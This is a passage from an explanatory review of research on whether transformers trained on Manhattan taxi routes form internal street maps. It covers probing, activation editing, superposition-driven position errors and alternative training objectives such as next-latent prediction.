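The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes imply. Their algorithm follows a route along real streets until the first illegal move, then adds a street in the direction of that move. It considers intersections within a set distance, such as half a mile, and connects the new street to the one that lets it follow the rest of the route for longest. For the random-walk network, the resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others.

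As a control, Vafa and colleagues changed one direction at random in 20% of correct routes, to match the network's share of invalid routes. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one, so isolated wrong directions do not explain the network's strange map.

However, the control does not rule out that a network has a correct internal map but loses track of its position. After a single wrong label, the rest of a corrupted route still continues from the correct next intersection, so the algorithm will tend to add a street leading there. If a network loses track of its position, the rest of its route may instead fit an intersection several blocks away, perhaps in the wrong direction, and the algorithm would then draw an impossible street.

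### An accurate map in the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues looked for a spatial map in the large model trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, nearest-mean decoding at layer 18 identified the intersection correctly on at least 90% of visits during new rides.

The linear readout of coordinates described earlier had an R² of 0.988 on held-out intersections, compared with 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude in an untrained network. Most of the held-out intersections presumably had neighbours in the data used to fit the readout, so holding out a whole district would have been a harder test.

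An R² of 0.988 leaves a typical error of 11% of the coordinate's standard deviation. If the intersections were spread evenly along 20 km of island, that would be about 600 metres, or seven to eight short blocks. The linear readout recovers Manhattan's shape but is too coarse to explain how a decoder can identify the exact intersection, so the activations must also contain information specific to each intersection.

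Beckmann and colleagues say they do not show that the network uses these coordinates. Their evidence that it uses spatial information comes from other experiments.

### Distances that follow legal moves

The distances between the same activations, however, match legal moves more closely than location. The intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves, so Beckmann and colleagues grouped the average activations at layer 18 into 104 clusters by similarity. They compared these clusters with the sets of legal moves and with 104 geographic clusters, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The score was 0.574 for legal moves and 0.192 for location.

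As described earlier, location had a modest effect among intersections with the same legal moves. The average cosine similarity was 0.290 for the closest fifth of pairs and 0.213 for the farthest fifth. For vectors of length 1, Euclidean distance is √(2 − 2 × cosine), so these averages correspond to distances of 1.19 and 1.25. The activations for the farthest pairs are therefore only about 5% farther apart than those for the closest pairs.

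A naive distance classifier, which calls two intersections neighbours if their activations are close enough, would do badly here. In much of Manhattan, one-way streets alternate between eastbound and westbound, and many avenues alternate in direction too. On an idealised grid of this kind, neighbouring intersections never have the same legal moves, and the closest intersections that do are two blocks apart. If activations contained only legal moves, the classifier would reject every true neighbour and accept intersections at opposite ends of the island that have the same moves. A researcher would conclude that the network has no map, or a scrambled one.

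The real activations encode more than legal moves, so the result would be less extreme, but the error would probably be in the same direction. Comparing only intersections with the same legal moves removes most of this problem. The coordinate probe avoids it by giving little weight to the directions that encode legal moves.

The relative influence of location and legal moves on the activations also changes during training. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network over 300,000 updates. After 1,500 updates, its average activations gave the exact set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but only 9% of intersections were identifiable on at least 90% of visits. By the end, both figures were about 99%. The share of intersections whose activation was closest to the average for their own set of legal moves peaked at 98% after 10,000 updates and then fell to 89%. A distance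 probe used early in training would therefore measure little except legal moves.

### Moving the taxi

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the large network uses its record of the current intersection by editing that record. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were both one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the ride reached X, they subtracted the mean-difference direction for X at layer 11 and added the one for T, each at 1.5 times its normal strength. They counted the edit as successful if the network's top prediction was the move that leads from T to the destination.

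This worked in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with the directions of random intersections. Edits along a linear probe's weights succeeded at most 59% of the time. The researchers had used the same 200 scenes to choose the strength of the edit from 25 combinations, so 93% somewhat overstates the success rate. Across all eligible scenes, the rate was between 82% and 87% in this network and two smaller ones, compared with less than 0.1% without an edit.

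The network therefore uses its record of the current intersection, but such an edit would work equally well if the network stored intersections as unrelated labels. Two further experiments test whether the network also represents where the streets lead.

In one test, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction into a nearly neutral prompt, gave the network a legal move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions became more active. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and among the top five for 93.3%.

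In the other, they fitted a separate linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict the next intersection from the activation at the current one. The probes picked the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time on intersections left out of the fit, compared with 0.03% when the targets were shuffled. The activations must therefore share some structure across intersections, or probes fitted at some intersections could not work at others. This structure need not be coordinates, because an activation could contain direct information about the neighbouring intersections.

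The clearest evidence that a taxi model uses spatial information comes from the "goal compass" described by Beckmann and colleagues, a plane in activation space whose angle represents the direction from the current intersection to the destination. On new rides, the angle predicted this direction with a median error of 18.1°, compared with 90° for guessing. When the researchers set the angle themselves, the taxi's direction of travel over the next 12 moves differed from the chosen direction by a median of 18.1° as well.

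For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass lowered the arrival rate from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane left the arrival rate at 94%. The network thus has separable mechanisms for keeping moves legal and for steering towards the destination.

The direction between two places depends on both positions, so the compass may well use the coordinates that the probe found. But the network could also have learned many of the directions case by case. The training set's 4.7 billion tokens far outnumber the roughly 21 million ordered pairs of intersections, though most of the tokens come from moments when the destination was fairly close. To test whether the compass uses the coordinates, a researcher could shift the encoded latitude, leave the rest of the intersection's code unchanged, and check whether the compass direction changes.

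### How an accurate map can lead to illegal moves

The random-walk network updates a running estimate of its position using the positions encoded at earlier tokens, rather than recomputing it from the full list of moves each time. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing these encoded positions lowered the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing all but the last six lowered it only to 91.7%.

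This estimate is vulnerable because the network represents different intersections with overlapping directions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. A space of 1,600 dimensions cannot hold 4,516 perpendicular directions, and 90% of the variance in these directions lies in just 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's direction is only 48° from the most similar other direction.

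If the current intersection's direction is active with strength s, an intersection whose direction has cosine c with it automatically has an activity of s × c. Noise can make this wrong intersection the most active one if it adds more than

s × (1 − c)

In typical harmless slips, s was 360, c was 0.65 and the noise was about 56. The noise has to contribute 126, a little over twice its usual size, for a similar intersection to win. For an unrelated intersection, with c near 0, the noise has to contribute 360, which almost never happens.

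In the worst failures, s was only about 171, so noise of that size, about three times the usual level, was enough for an unrelated intersection to pass the threshold. That is rare for any one intersection, but there are thousands of them. If the noise followed a bell curve and stayed at its usual level of 56, about five unrelated intersections would pass at any moment.

Grouping intersections by their legal moves makes many position errors harmless, because the intersections most easily confused tend to have the same legal moves. If the network mistakes one for another, its next move is usually still legal, and its record of earlier positions can then help correct the estimate. An error becomes dangerous when the signal is so weak that the network can mistake an intersection for a less similar one.

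The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up only 0.1% of all situations in ordinary rides, because random walks usually start close to where they end, at a median distance of 9 moves. The pairs of places that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps are a median of 32 moves apart. On pairs like these, such unfamiliar situations made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal move.

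Beckmann and colleagues classified 1,681 illegal moves by what was active just beforehand. In 25% of cases, the most active intersection was a wrong but partly similar one, and in 29% it was an almost unrelated one. In another 24%, the correct intersection was still the most active, but others contributed enough to favour an illegal move. In 16%, noise combined with a signal to abandon the ride. Removing the noise at layer 18 lowered the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90% in these four groups.

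They could also cause such errors by pushing the activation towards a wrong intersection that was already partly active. They tested this in 400 undisturbed situations late in a ride. At the highest strength, the push made the top prediction an illegal move in 48% of cases, and each of these moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. Random edits of the same size did so in 12% of cases.

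### How much of the criticism this answers

Beckmann and colleagues tested 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair leading to the same intersection. They decoded the correct intersection from both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The low compression score therefore does not seem to mean that the network fails to encode when two routes have led to the same intersection.

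A second test kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. As the distance to the destination increased from 1–4 moves to 61–99, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, and illegal moves in the continuations rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. The decoded intersections were still correct 99.8% of the time. Low scores therefore mostly reflect errors later in the ride rather than a failure to recognise the shared intersection.

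A high compression score can also be misleading, because a network can predict the same wrong continuations after two routes to the same place. Early in its training, the smaller network scored 0.40 although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the streets.

The detour results fit the same explanation. A single forced move did not noticeably weaken the position signal, but repeated forced moves pushed the taxi away from its destination and kept it away until late in the ride, when the signal is weakest.

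To test whether the network failed only because it lost track of its position, the researchers added the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which eliminated about two thirds of the failures. But successful detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, about a quarter of the way to 100%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, about a third of the way to 1. Either the edit was too weak to restore the position fully, or something else also goes wrong. For instance, the network sometimes stopped in the wrong place on detours.

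The findings narrow the original claim more than they refute it. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world model by what a network generates. It must accept every legal sequence and reject every illegal one. The random-walk network still does not meet this definition, whatever the cause, but this no longer implies that its internal map is as incoherent as the one drawn from its routes.

The defence also applies to only one of the three original networks, the one trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues found much weaker maps in the other two, which were trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths. The street probes were right 89.2% of the time for the random-walk network, 23.5% for the shortest-path network and 12.2% for the noisy-shortest-path network. For the latter two, the activations support the original criticism.

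### A position score of 91% or 13%

A linear classifier identified the shortest-path network's current intersection 91% of the time, but only 12.7% of intersections were decodable by Beckmann and colleagues' measure.

Part of the gap comes from the decoder. In a direct comparison on this network, a trained classifier was 92.3% accurate and nearest-mean decoding 53.9%. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two places, p = 0 and p = 1, and an activation of

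h = (p + z, z)

where z is 2 or −2 depending on the ride, for example on the direction of the destination. A trained classifier can subtract the second number from the first and recover p every time. The average activations of the two places are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so nearest-mean decoding depends only on whether the first number is above ½. That number is mostly z, and the decoder is right only half the time.

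The rest of the gap comes from the scoring. The 12.7% is the share of intersections that nearest-mean decoding identified on at least 90% of visits, not an average accuracy, so an intersection identified on 80% of visits counts as a failure.

The classifier's 91% score also depends on its training data including every intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the current intersection's direction and tested them on held-out intersections, accuracy was 50.3% for shortest paths and 33.2% for noisy shortest paths, compared with over 99% for random walks. The classifier's score is therefore evidence that the activations distinguish most intersections, but not that they do so in the same way across the city.

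The classifier read position best, but its directions worked less well for editing position than mean-difference directions did. On the shortest-path network, moving the taxi succeeded in 20.5% of scenes with the classifier's directions and 35.5% with mean-difference directions. This is probably because, as explained earlier, a probe's weights show how to read a property but not how the activation changes with it.

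The compression test is also harder for this network because the test's pairs of routes come from random walks, and the network was trained only on shortest paths. The network's score of 0.10 may partly reflect unfamiliar routes. A rough estimate of position and direction may be enough to follow shortest paths, and steering this network's goal compass worked, with a median error of 25.8°.

### Training a network to predict its next activation

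An ordinary transformer can look back at the whole ride, so next-token training doesn't force it to summarise its position in one activation. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added an objective that does. During training, a small second network f receives the last-layer activation hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, and predicts the transformer's next activation:

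ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

If this prediction and the next-token prediction were both perfect, hₜ would have to contain everything from the past that matters for the rest of the ride. One could predict a token from hₜ, compute the next activation, predict another token, and so on, without using the earlier part of the sequence. After training, f is discarded and the transformer runs as usual.

In narrow 48-layer networks trained with six passes through the random walks instead of one, next-latent prediction raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. It also raised the share of valid routes under 75% random detours from 85% to 95% and lowered the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations spread over, from 160 to 53. Multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several upcoming tokens, did equally well on detours and had a similar rank of 58, but its compression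 score was 0.64.

These compression scores are not comparable with the original score of 0.50, because Teoh and colleagues tested only pairs of places at most 50 moves apart. Beckmann and colleagues later ran the original tests on the released networks. In the detour tests, they forced the networks to take the least likely legal move 75% of the time.

| Random-walk network | Street probe, held-out intersections | Rides without illegal moves | Successful detours | Compression |
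|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, next-token | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Small, next-token | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| Small, next-latent | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.56 |

Under the same tests, next-latent prediction improved behaviour only slightly. Its main effect was on the street probe. This is unsurprising because the added objective trains the network to make its next activation predictable from the current one and the move. The network also lost track of its position less often, on 0.24% of steps instead of 0.56%. The small networks may have outperformed the large one partly because they trained on six times as many tokens.

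The two street tests give different results for this network. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction and supplied a move, the correct next intersection was among the top five for only 17.5% of streets, compared with 39.7% for the small next-token network and 93.5% for the large one. They suspect that the nearly neutral prompt, which supplies only one earlier position, works poorly for some networks. They therefore treat success on this test as evidence that a network represents the streets, but don't take failure as evidence that it doesn't.

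Changing the training objective has less effect when the data remain shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict up to eight tokens ahead. In their best version, they also trained the predicted activations to be close to those the network produced later in the route. Accuracy for the current intersection rose from 92.6% to 96.7%, but compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, and distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

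Training a model to predict further ahead can make illegal moves more probable. Zhong and colleagues give the example of two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because D also leads to E, a network that learns to predict E two steps after A also strengthens the connection from A to D, a move that never occurs in the data. On a random graph of 100 places, training to predict four tokens ahead raised the average probability of such a shortcut from 0.003% to 0.010%. Adding the pull towards later activations reduced it to 0.006%.

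On the taxi data, the same combination raised the average cosine similarity between activations from 0.69 to 0.85 when two routes had reached the same intersection with the same destination. Without the corresponding figure for different intersections, the increase could mean either that the network merges routes to the same place more fully or that all its activations have become more alike. The lower distinction precision is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.
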